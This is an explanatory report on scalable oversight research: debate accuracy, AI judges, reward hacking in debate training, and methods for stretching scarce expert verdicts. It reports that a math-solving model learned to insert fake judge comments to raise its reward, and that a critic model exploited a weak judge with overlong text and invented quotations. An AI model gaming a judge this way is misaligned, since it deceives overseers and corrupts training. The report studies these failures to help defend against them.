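Debate corrected many false beliefs, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Voting did better, but letting people discuss the debate with one another made no difference. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate or discussion were right 74% of the time, so a developer could discard the less confident verdicts. The results for AI judges were mixed (the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance), so developers can't assume that what helps people will also help a weak model used in their place.

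### Training against a judge who hears objections

These experiments tested judges on answers from systems that had not trained on their verdicts. Training on those verdicts would push a system towards answers that exploit the mistakes judges still make even with help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using an AI model as the judge.

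In one study, a system wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a second copy of it criticised each solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in this training.

Without a critic, the writer learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution contained them. Its reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed stable. The writer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and then held up, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

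The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers penalised it for exceeding a limit of at most 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the writer reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to such tricks unless developers restrict the debaters. The experiment covered only mathematics and had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether a critic would protect people from persuasive errors in subjects where the truth is less clear-cut.

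### Judgements that are merely scarce

Some tasks are too hard for anyone to judge, while others can be judged well by an expert, but not often enough. If an editor needs half an hour to judge a story, 100,000 verdicts would take her 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Debate doesn't solve this problem, because she would also have to read the debates.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to make a few expert verdicts go further. One small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote stories of 1,000 words, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. In each case, a copy of the writing model also served as a cheap grader. Their most successful method works as follows:

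1. The expert judges some of the writer's attempts and explains her verdicts.
2. The grader trains on these explanations and scores.
3. The writer trains against the grader for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert judges some of the new attempts, the grader trains on those too, and the writer continues.

Ye and Benton compared this with training on the expert's verdict for every attempt, which took around 100,000 verdicts. This training raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of this improvement the methods that used fewer expert verdicts achieved.

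| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with a rubric or examples in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer verdicts | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on the expert's verdicts | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For stories, a lighter version of the retraining achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer verdicts. When a grader learned only the expert's scores and not her explanations, the writer began to exploit it within 200 steps of each update.

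The expert in these experiments was a stronger Claude model. Human experts may be less consistent and may have different taste, since Li and colleagues found that language models undervalue expert prose. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The expert was much more capable than the writer, whereas a person judging work beyond human ability would be less capable than the writer. The method reproduces an expert's judgement, including any mistakes, so it helps only when the expert can already judge well.

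### Finding the level at which help fails

The original argument assumed that people can recognise success. With assistants, it needs only the weaker assumption that people can recognise success after the assistants have done part of the checking. The evidence for this is stronger where people can confirm what an assistant tells them, as with bugs in code, than where they have to decide which of two arguments to believe. Assistants can help even less with matters of taste. They can tell a reader whether a novel's plot is consistent, but she has to read it to find out whether she enjoys it.

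Help will probably also become less effective as the supervised systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four games in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but in every game the rate fell as the stronger system improved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so there is little evidence from real use.

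To measure where assisted judgement fails, researchers need to know answers that the judges don't. In an approach called sandwiching, non-experts judge with an AI system's help and researchers compare their verdicts with those of experts. Sandwiching stops working when no expert knows the answer. Researchers can still plant flaws, wait to see how things turn out, or use problems that a program can check, keeping the program's result from the judges. But these substitutes may mislead. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder to spot and more serious on average than the ones people had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

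The clearest sign that help has failed would be judges still accepting wrong results as often as right ones. On hard tasks, judges can fail even if they accept right results somewhat more often, because wrong results far outnumber right ones. If a system succeeded only once in 100 attempts, and judges accepted right and wrong results at the rates found in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, only about 1.3% of the accepted results would be right.

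Judges who do well before a model is trained on their approval may still fail afterwards. Kenton and colleagues' experiment could detect this because the researchers tracked correct answers that the judge never saw. A version with human judges could repeat the training on increasingly hard problems, giving the judges the best available help. If approval rose during training while the number of correct answers fell, assisted judgement would have failed at that level of difficulty.
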